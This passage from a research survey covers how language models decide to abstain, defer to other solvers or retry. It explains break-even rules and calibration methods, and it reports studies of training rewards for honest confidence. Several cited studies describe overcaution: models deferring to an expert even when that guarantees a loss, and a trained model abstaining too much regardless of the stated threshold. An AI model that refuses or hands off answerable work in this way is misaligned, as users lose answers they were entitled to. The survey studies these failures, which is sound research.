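A decisive experiment would give the same models the same questions and vary the threshold and the penalty independently. Each model would first answer every question with no option to abstain, and state its confidence in a separate conversation. Researchers would also record log-probability confidence where possible. They would then ask the questions again, stating a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90% and a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points. These penalties imply the same three thresholds, so the stated threshold would match the penalty in some prompts and conflict with it in others. Other prompts would state only the threshold, only the penalty or neither.

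A regression could then estimate the separate effects:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*T* + β₃*K*)

Here *C* is the confidence measured beforehand, *T* is the stated threshold and *K* is the threshold implied by the penalty. If only *C* affected abstention, the model would be following its confidence under a fixed policy, like the hypothetical model with its 40% threshold. If *C* and *T* had an effect but *K* did not, the model could apply a threshold it was given but would not derive one from the stakes, and both original studies would be right about that model. If *K* had an effect in the prompts that state only the penalty, that would show the model could derive a threshold. If *C* had no effect, the abstentions would have some other cause, such as a habit of declining certain topics.

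The experiment would need both a numbered abstain option and free answers, with several paraphrases of each, because a single wording could push abstention close to zero or 100% and hide the other effects. It should also include a version in which the model calculates the break-even confidence before it decides. If the penalty then changed how often the model abstained, the earlier failure would have been due to the calculation rather than an unwillingness to abstain.

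Moon's study comes close to this design. It crossed stated thresholds with two answer formats on the same questions, but its main comparison used penalty wording at only one threshold, and that prompt also stated the threshold. Its models had at most 32 billion parameters and may not be representative, because the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated threshold rose.

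## Deferral: the model's own choice and outside rules

Unlike abstention, deferral hands the question to another solver, so that solver's quality matters as well as the model's own confidence.

Papers use "confidence-based deferral" for two arrangements. Sometimes the model itself chooses to hand a question over. More often, a program compares the model's confidence with a threshold and decides whether to hand the question over. A model that hands over the questions it is likely to get wrong shows metacognitive control. When a program makes that decision, the result shows only that the model's confidence carries useful information, as when Wang and colleagues applied the break-even rule to RiskEval answers afterwards.

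### When deferring pays

The same rule applies whether the model or a program decides. Suppose a right answer is worth one point and deferring costs *c*. The first solver has a probability *p*₁ of being right, and the second has a probability *p*₂. Keeping the question has an expected score of *p*₁ and deferring it has an expected score of *p*₂ − *c*, so deferring is better when

*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*

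Suppose deferring deducts 0.05 points. If the first solver has a 0.60 chance of answering a question correctly and the second has a 0.62 chance, deferring has an expected score of 0.57, so the first solver should answer despite its uncertainty. If the chances are 0.80 and 0.95, deferring has an expected score of 0.90, so the first solver should defer even though it would probably be right. A system that deferred whenever the first solver's confidence was below 70% would choose wrongly both times, losing an expected 0.03 points on the first question and 0.10 on the second.

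Low confidence is therefore a good reason to defer only if the second solver does sufficiently better on the same questions. This is a practical problem because Moran and Whiting found that models largely agree about which questions are hard. A plain confidence threshold is correct when the second solver is equally reliable on every question, because the right-hand side of the rule *p*₁ < *p*₂ − *c* is then a fixed number.

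The decision to defer also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the rule becomes (1 + *L*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁) > *c*. With a penalty of three points, the second solver's advantage needs to exceed only 0.0125, so deferring becomes the better choice on the 0.60 question as well.

### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested how well 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 chose when to defer. Each model first answered questions from GPQA and SimpleQA alone, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. In the game that followed, the prompt showed 50 earlier questions and whether a teammate had answered each one correctly. The model could then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, with the aim of maximizing the team's correct answers. Passing carried no penalty, so a model should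 have passed whenever its own chance of being right was below the teammate's accuracy.

The game never asks for a confidence rating, but a model could delegate fairly well without assessing itself if it handed off questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human-rated difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The results are partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after accounting for these controls.

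Many models delegated more often on questions they had earlier got wrong, but the partial correlation was never above 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. For the models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also used the entropy of the original answer:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

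With four options, entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one of them and 2 when it spreads the probability evenly. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

A model can choose to delegate without any self-assessment. If its probability is split among four answers, each answer may be less likely than the option to delegate. Ackerman tested some models in a version where they first chose only between answering and delegating, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. The effect was smaller but mostly remained. The same problem could affect Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, which listed abstaining as option 5 after the answers and included no such check.

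#### Why the teams did badly

The models used their confidence too little to help their teams much. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the team's better member, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member. Most models would have done better by always answering or always delegating, depending on the teammate.

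A general bias for or against delegating was part of the problem. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one who had answered every earlier question correctly. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. Grok 3 leaned towards delegating, and it sometimes passed a question to a teammate who had got 5 out of 50 right even though its explanation included the answer it would have given. Ackerman suspects that these biases come from the training that shapes a model's conversational style.

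The models also misjudged which questions they could answer well. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance by the model. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions that called for a number, although they had answered those better than average.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it answered earlier, but not the answer it gave, and is told that the answer was wrong and to choose another. It has to work out what it would say so that it can avoid that answer, but it doesn't have to judge its chance of being right.

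Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the results with a neutral prompt: "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) / (1 − change rate with the neutral prompt)

A model that changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 60% in the game scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which is roughly the highest score of any model.

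A model could also raise its score by guessing, by picking an implausible option or by answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the multiple-choice versions. Nearly all the models were right more often than chance on the questions they had originally missed, so guessing does not explain their answers. Most models that changed their answer switched to what had been their second choice, which counts against picking an implausible option. But several models became more uncertain in the game, as they would if answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions.

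Even these results suggest only a weak ability to anticipate answers. Models changed their answers more often when they had originally been unsure, but a model that could anticipate its answer should find a confident one easiest to avoid. The instruction may just have made the favoured option somewhat less likely, which would change the answer only when another option was almost as likely. OpenAI's models did best at this game despite their reluctance to delegate, so anticipating an answer and acting on doubt about it seem to be separate abilities.

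### Models that ask for help too often

Some models delegate too readily. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, found this in seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, tested with reasoning switched off. The models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could choose a fifth option to consult an expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy, a fixed fee and a penalty for waiting. A right answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned nothing.

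At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model scored at most −0.5 if it deferred to the expert and the expert was right, but 0 if it gave a wrong answer itself, so deferring was a mistake whatever the model's confidence. The seven models still deferred on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a wider test of 46 models, including OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 28 deferred at a rate reliably above 5% at this penalty, and 16 at a rate reliably above 50%.

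All seven models still asked for help more often on questions where their log-probability confidence, measured with a separate prompt, was low. The expert's accuracy barely affected how often they asked. Raising it from 60% to 95%, with no costs, should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. In terms of the deferral rule, the models' choices depended somewhat on *p*₁ and hardly at all on *p*₂ or *c*.

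Arithmetic explains some of this. In a separate task with no questions to answer, the models almost always identified the larger of two numbers. They chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when they had to work it out from the accuracies and the cost, but 83.4% to 99.7% of the time when the prompt supplied both expected scores. However, adding a table of scores to real questions made the models' own answers less accurate. In the three models that You and colleagues tested this way, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 35.6 points in the original version of the test.

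The two studies conflict less than they seem to. You et al. included a model in their main experiment only if it asked for free help from an 80% accurate expert between 5% and 95% of the time, which excluded the models most reluctant to ask.

#### Inserting doubt before a tool call

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested whether stated doubt causes delegation. They took a model's reasoning about a problem, appended either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer.", and let the model continue by answering or calling a search tool. The preceding text was identical in both cases, so any difference in the model's choice came from the added sentence.

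In all nine open models and on both sets of questions, doubt led to more tool calls than confidence did, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, 2 points more than if the same number of decisions had been changed at random. A change counted as appropriate if the model ended up calling the tool on a problem it had failed alone, or answering without the tool on a problem it had solved alone.

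Theron found the same pattern with low confidence tags, which made models recheck sound and faulty reasoning about equally often. This pattern shows that models do not weigh inserted doubt against any knowledge of their own ability. It is not evidence that they fail to follow confidence, because the inserted sentence contained no information about the particular problem, and a model that always followed it would do no better than random. Without an inserted sentence, models called the tool more on problems they could not solve, but the median difference was only 5.6 points.

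Saxena and Upadhyay also offered a free expert that the prompt described as always correct. The models still answered 19% to 96% of problems themselves, depending on the model and the questions. This matches the reluctance to defer that Ackerman found, but Saxena and Upadhyay tested newer models and stated the expert's reliability outright.

### Cascades run by a program

In a model cascade, a small, cheap model answers first, and a program passes the question to a larger model if the small model's confidence is too low. The idea predates chatbots. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al., 2023) describes the standard version for classifiers, in which a model's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any label, and the cascade stops at the first model whose confidence reaches its threshold. This method needs no retraining and often performs as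 well as more complicated ones. Jitkrittum and colleagues found this puzzling enough to analyse, because the threshold doesn't depend on how well the next model will do.

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) comes closer to the full rule by routing questions according to the difference between the small and large models' confidence, after calibrating both. The two confidence figures are comparable only if 80% means the same chance of being correct for both models. On five tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, this method consistently worked better than the same comparison without calibration.

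A system can also route queries by a language model's verbal confidence, but the results are mixed. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that stated confidence matched correctness poorly, whether models gave it with the answer or in a follow-up, though it could help when combined with other methods. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of deferral in grading student work, cites a benchmark of models with at most 8 billion parameters, in which trained probes and token probabilities were better guides for routing than verbal confidence. Internal signals can also fail. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the token entropy of small models was close to zero for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them.

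A program can make better deferral decisions than a model does, even without using the model's confidence on individual questions. You et al. had eight models answer each of 2,000 trivia questions or consult Qwen3-32B, then had a program apply the deferral rule to the same stored answers. The rule scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own decisions. A version that used only each model's overall accuracy, measured beforehand, did equally well or slightly better. Nearly all the gain came from applying the point penalties correctly, and the models' confidence on individual questions added no measurable benefit.

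Some systems combine the model's own choice with an outside rule. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained with different penalties for errors decide whether to answer or say "I don't know", and a program passes each unanswered question to the next, less cautious model. On a set of mathematics problems, this got 89.97% right with an average of 1.58 queries. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes handing over part-way through an answer, when a learned estimate of eventual success falls too low. It uses token entropy only as evidence for that estimate, because a model can be confidently wrong.

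### Using confidence to decide on retries

A program can also send a question back to the same model. Cao, Qin and colleagues (*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, May 2026) built such a system after finding that models did not reliably adjust their reasoning to their confidence.

Cao and colleagues gave 100 problems to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model rated its chance of success before starting, which they call a "feeling of knowing", and rated its answer afterwards, which they call a "judgment of learning". Psychologists would call the second rating retrospective confidence, because the answer has already been given. Findings about human judgments of learning therefore don't carry over to it.

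Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, but the length of the models' reasoning followed no common pattern. Claude models often reasoned for less time on problems they were confident about, while several open models reasoned for longer. The paper's title is too sweeping, because the Claude pattern is roughly what control would look like. Spending longer on a doubtful problem is also not always worthwhile, as Metcalfe and Kornell argued about students.

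#### How the system works

The program prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its first rating, then for an answer with a second rating and a reason for it. A classifier uses the two ratings to accept or reject the answer. Cao and colleagues fitted it to the 100 problems, none of which appeared in the later tests. If the classifier rejects the answer, the model tries again, for up to four attempts in total. On each retry, the model sees its previous answers, ratings and reasons but not its previous reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate judge picks one without seeing the ratings.

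| Test | Questions | Single attempt | With the system | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert-level questions) | 668 | 48.0% | 60.0% | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 388 | 74.3% | 84.3% | 2.6 |
| R-Bench-V (reasoning about images) | 803 | 36.1% | 41.1% | 3.2 |
| All | 1,859 | 48.3% | 56.9% | 2.4 |

The gains came from problems where the model's first rating of its answer was low or middling. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems with low ratings but fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on those with high ratings.

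#### How much of the gain comes from confidence

Unlike a single attempt, the system allows retries, tells the model about its earlier doubts and has a judge choose among the answers. Cao and colleagues isolated the contribution of confidence by comparing the system, on a sample of 100 test questions, with one that made the same number of retries on questions chosen at random.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | First answer right when the program stopped there |
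|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 44.0% | 1 | – |
| Retries chosen at random | 45.7% | 2.58 | 42.6% |
| Retries chosen by confidence | 47.0% | 2.58 | 76.7% |
| Four attempts, keeping the most confident | 44.0% | 4 | – |

Of the 3-point gain, 1.7 points came with the extra attempts and 1.3 came from using confidence to decide where to use them. The 1.3-point difference is about one question in 100, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the full system runs from 37% to 57%. The full set of 1,859 questions had no random-retry comparison, so we don't know how much of the 8.6-point gain is due to confidence.

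The last column is better evidence that the ratings helped identify answers that needed no more work. When the program accepted a first answer, that answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random. On the full set, the system scored 56.9% at $0.78 per question, while making four attempts at every question and letting a model choose among them scored 53.7% at $1.42.

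Keeping the most confident of four answers to the same question did no better than a single attempt. Confidence ratings varied about 5.6 times as much between questions as between attempts at one question.

The experiment also did not test the model's own control, because the program never let Claude choose between submitting an answer and trying again. The gain therefore does not show that Claude would have chosen badly. Cao and colleagues ran the full system only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed all their checks for discrimination and calibration.

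### Learning when to correct an agent

An agent takes many steps, so a program watching it must decide when to intervene as well as whether to. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026), Li, Duan and colleagues measured the value of intervening at every point. They reported results for two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on simulated apps, household tasks and online shopping. They call an intervention "steering", but it means adding a message to the agent's context and is unrelated to activation steering.

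They recorded 1,864 complete runs. They then went back to every step except the last and let the agent finish again after adding a message, trying four kinds of message at each step. One made the agent reflect on its goal, one came from a critic, one gave the next action chosen by a stronger model, and one offered advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The value of an intervention is the final score with the added message minus the original score.

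Fourteen measures of uncertainty, taken from the agents' token probabilities, together predicted fairly well which runs would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but they were poor at predicting where help would work. The best single measure for predicting where help would work was the probability the model gave to "True" when judging its own step. Even so, within a typical failed run, its rank correlation with the benefit of advice was only 0.15, and it was among the weakest measures at detecting failing runs. Help could also lower scores. On the app tasks, a message at a random step of a successful run reduced the average score (from 0 to 1) by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen.

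Li and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict the benefit of intervening from all 14 measures. It intervenes at the step with the highest predicted benefit, if that benefit exceeds a threshold set to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. This is a form of the cascade rule, because the program estimates how much help would improve the outcome rather than how likely the agent is to fail. Gemma completed 69.0% of the app tasks without intervention. When the program could review a finished run and go back, training it to predict failure raised the completion rate to only 69.3%, while training it on the measured benefits raised the rate to 73.4%.

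The best point to intervene often differed from the point where the agent went wrong. In runs that could be rescued, help worked best in the middle of the run, but the first step judged to be an error usually came in the last third.

The program improved on no intervention in all 12 combinations of task, agent and method, by an average of 7.8 points. Nearly half of the combined gain comes from Qwen's two results on the household tasks, and without them the average is 4.9 points. Qwen gained 18.6 points on those tasks when the program intervened during the run, but it gained 16.5 when every run received a single message. The method also takes a lot of preparation, because each new agent and task needs its own set of repeated runs.

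Verbal confidence was little use for this purpose. Gemma stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and a program that relied only on verbal confidence gained at most about a third as much on the app tasks.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

None of these programs guarantees a limit on how often the answers it accepts will be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) presents a method for choosing a threshold that keeps errors among accepted answers within a guaranteed limit set by the user, such as 10%. Everything the program rejects can go to a person or another model.

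The method needs a set of test questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, the program counts how many answers it would accept and what share of them are wrong. That share could be low by luck, so the program calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. With *n* accepted answers, an observed error rate *R* and a chance γ that the bound fails, one version of the bound is

*R* + √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*)

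The program then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and a threshold accepts 400 answers, of which 20 (5%) are wrong. With γ at 0.05, the bound is 11.1%, so the threshold fails. If it accepts 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, the bound falls to 8.9% and the threshold qualifies. A more exact calculation, based on the binomial distribution, gives a bound of about 7% for the first case, so 400 answers would have been enough.

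Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The proof accounts for this by fixing the candidates in advance and dividing the permitted chance of failure among them. With 20 candidates and an overall chance of 5%, each gets 0.25%. Dong and Shinnou's experiments instead tried every observed score and gave each the full permitted chance, so the strict guarantee does not cover their thresholds.

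The experiments covered seven older models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured uncertainty by semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning, so the models did not report any confidence themselves. On a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 16.8% of the time when it answered every question. With a 5% error limit and the binomial bound, the program accepted 66% of its answers, and 4.4% of those were wrong.

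For weaker models, the program often reported that it could not meet the limit. Vicuna-7B was wrong 41% of the time, and no threshold met the 5% limit in any of 100 random splits of the data. For Vicuna-13B, a threshold qualified in only 14 splits, and the accepted answers in those splits had an average error rate of 5.5%, just over the limit. When thresholds rarely qualify, those that do have probably qualified by chance.

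The guarantee applies to the average error rate across accepted answers, not to any particular answer. It also depends on future questions resembling the test questions. If users start asking about something new, the error rate can exceed the limit without any warning from the program.

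## Whether training can tie self-assessment to action

If models answer despite their doubts because training has rewarded them for answering, different rewards might change what they do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

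guessing: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, abstaining: 0

Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. This holds even for a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence target in the instructions of these existing benchmarks and setting the penalty for a mistake by the break-even rule, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above the target. For example, a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points. They argue that separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because a model that always guesses would still score higher on all the other benchmarks than one that abstains when unsure.

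This argument is about what the scores reward, and models may learn something different. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide experimental support for the argument. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that treated abstaining as a wrong answer, its abstention rate on a set of factual questions fell from about 8% to almost zero.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Removing the incentive to guess helps only if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained this ability directly. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives the reward

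*R* = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
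| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If a model states confidence *q* in an answer that has probability *p* of being correct, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*.

With the penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The correctness term prevents this. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties, such as a logarithmic one, lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

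Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Training for correctness alone left a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The combined reward brought these to 0.03 and 0.69, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% when training for correctness alone). The improvement carried over to six other datasets, where the calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46 and the AUROC was 0.68 instead of 0.50. However, the model could still assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

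This reward trains monitoring, since the model never has to withhold anything. But *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is closely related to a reward for abstaining. Suppose a program withholds an answer whenever the model's stated confidence *q* is below a threshold *t*. The program scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for an abstention, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which equals Damani and colleagues' reward. A model trained this way learns to state the confidence that would be most useful to a program with an unknown threshold.

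### Two signals behind trained confidence

A model could learn to predict its accuracy in more than one way. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions came from five datasets covering science, medicine and arithmetic, and each had four or ten options. The test questions came from different categories than the training questions.

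Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (*r* = 0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. Part of the improvement may come from a change in measurement, because after training the researchers read confidence from the models' activations instead of asking for a number.

They then compared this trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, meaning the probability the model assigned to the right option. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

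consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*

Here *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options. If a model puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Confidence followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar questions it more closely followed the consistency of the model's answers. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model greatly overestimated its chances of being right on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence also shifted to following consistency when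 models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine.

Yax and colleagues compare the first signal to what an outside observer could learn by watching which topics a model gets right and wrong, and the second to reading one's own state of mind. The second signal appeared earlier in training and worked across subjects, but it misses mistakes that a model makes confidently. A model that always followed this signal when deciding whether to submit an answer would still submit those mistakes, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did with the deceptive questions.

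The study did not connect the trained confidence to any action. The weights added to predict accuracy left the network unable to answer questions, so the experimenters used one version of each model to answer and another to assess accuracy.

### From delegation to confidence reports

If a model's reports and decisions draw on the same internal signal, training one should improve the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence. The researchers compared this with how evenly the model spread its probability over the options when it answered the same question separately. The other task was a version of the Delegate Game.

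Training on the delegation task improved the confidence reports, even though the training labels were only "answer" or "delegate". This is evidence for a shared signal, because learning only when to output "delegate" should not make stated confidence more accurate. Llama's reports already matched its uncertainty better than chance before this training, so the training seems to have strengthened an existing link. Ackerman found that in models without special training, delegation decisions usually followed the models' uncertainty more closely than their stated confidence did, after controlling for how hard a question looked.

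In the reported transfer, training a model's decisions carried over to its stated confidence. The opposite direction matters more for control. If a model trained only to state accurate confidence began to delegate more selectively, better monitoring would have changed its behavior. Without that result, developers cannot assume that a reward like Damani and colleagues' will make a model delegate questions on which its confidence is low.

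The study also intervened on Llama's activations along directions related to its certainty about its answer. This changed its confidence reports but left its accuracy largely intact, so the effect did not come simply from disrupting its knowledge. The result shows that internal certainty affects the confidence Llama reports. Showing that it also affects delegation would require the same interventions during the Delegate Game.

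In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state a confidence level mostly sharpened an internal structure that was already there. Training it to write a marker when it became uncertain produced broader changes in the later layers. Teaching a model to interrupt its work with a signal of uncertainty may therefore require more internal change than teaching it to give a confidence level at the end.

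### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also reward the decision to answer or abstain. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a factual test, when the model received retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
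| Abstaining scores −1, like an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The TruthRL model gave about half as many wrong answers as the model trained with abstentions counted as errors, and only 6% fewer right ones. If the two models would otherwise have answered alike, the withdraw delta is about 0.45. This comparison is rough because the models were trained separately.

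As expected, models trained with a higher reward for abstaining abstained more often. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, answering is worthwhile above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence, and the trained models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Each reward was used to train a different model, so a user who wanted more caution would have to switch models.

#### One model for many thresholds

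Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt. They chose a random threshold for each training question and set the penalty to match, using almost exactly the instructions that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The model learned to be cautious in general. Its abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it abstained too much even when the threshold was zero. *Honesty over Accuracy*, which trained a separate model for each penalty, argued that a single model lacks the capacity to satisfy every preference about risk.

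*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO has a model respond to each question several times and makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. It also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

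Suppose half the responses to a question are wrong and half are abstentions, which score 0. A wrong answer scores −1 with a target of 50% and −9 with a target of 90%, so the average is −0.5 or −4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5 or 4.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives wrong answers −1 and abstentions +1 in both cases, so the target doesn't affect what the model learns from these responses. The size of the penalty affects the normalized scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

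He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets by a common factor, which doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. They trained Qwen3-4B with this method, which they call RLEC. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, abstention again stopped responding to the target. At least in this model, the earlier failure came from the training method, not a limit on what one model can learn.

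The trained model's own decisions about when to answer were also about as good as those of a program using stated confidence. He and colleagues compared RLEC with models trained on Damani and colleagues' reward. For those models, a program withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the target, *t*. Each right answer earned 1 − *t* points and each wrong one lost *t*, and scores were averaged over the eight benchmarks. The program did slightly better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), and RLEC did better with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.188 against 0.146). In RiskEval, by contrast, applying a rule to the models' confidence usually worked much better than letting the models decide.

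The larger RLEC model had learned to respond to the accuracy target, but this did not make up for poor monitoring on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. It could answer only 8.3% of them correctly and could not tell well enough when it was likely to be wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, and it scored −0.132, where never answering would have scored zero.

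### Rewarding revision

Training can also target self-correction, which models often do badly without such training. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried to teach it by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on examples of revised answers to mathematics problems.

| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
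|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs in which both answers are right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row describes a model that revises too freely. The last row describes a model that has learned to leave every answer's correctness unchanged. The researchers found that their fine-tuned models often made no edits. A model trained on a fixed collection of mistakes also became better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

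SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on answers that the model produces during training. The first stage rewards a good second answer while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement between them. Revising lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by about 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points.

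As with untrained models, this kind of gain does not show that the model detected its errors. The prompt for the second answer always included a statement that there might be a mistake, so the model never had to decide whether to check.

Some later methods make the assessment a separate step. SPOC alternates between writing a solution and verifying it, and S²R trains models to verify their work and then refine it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains preferences between individual reasoning steps, and reports more robust correction than when training starts with supervised examples. A written verdict makes control easier to test, because an experimenter can reverse the verdict and see whether the model still revises. S3C-MATH teaches correction by inserting wrong steps into correct solutions. This training may not carry over to a model's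 own mistakes, since models recover from planted mistakes much more often than from their own.

### Habits and control

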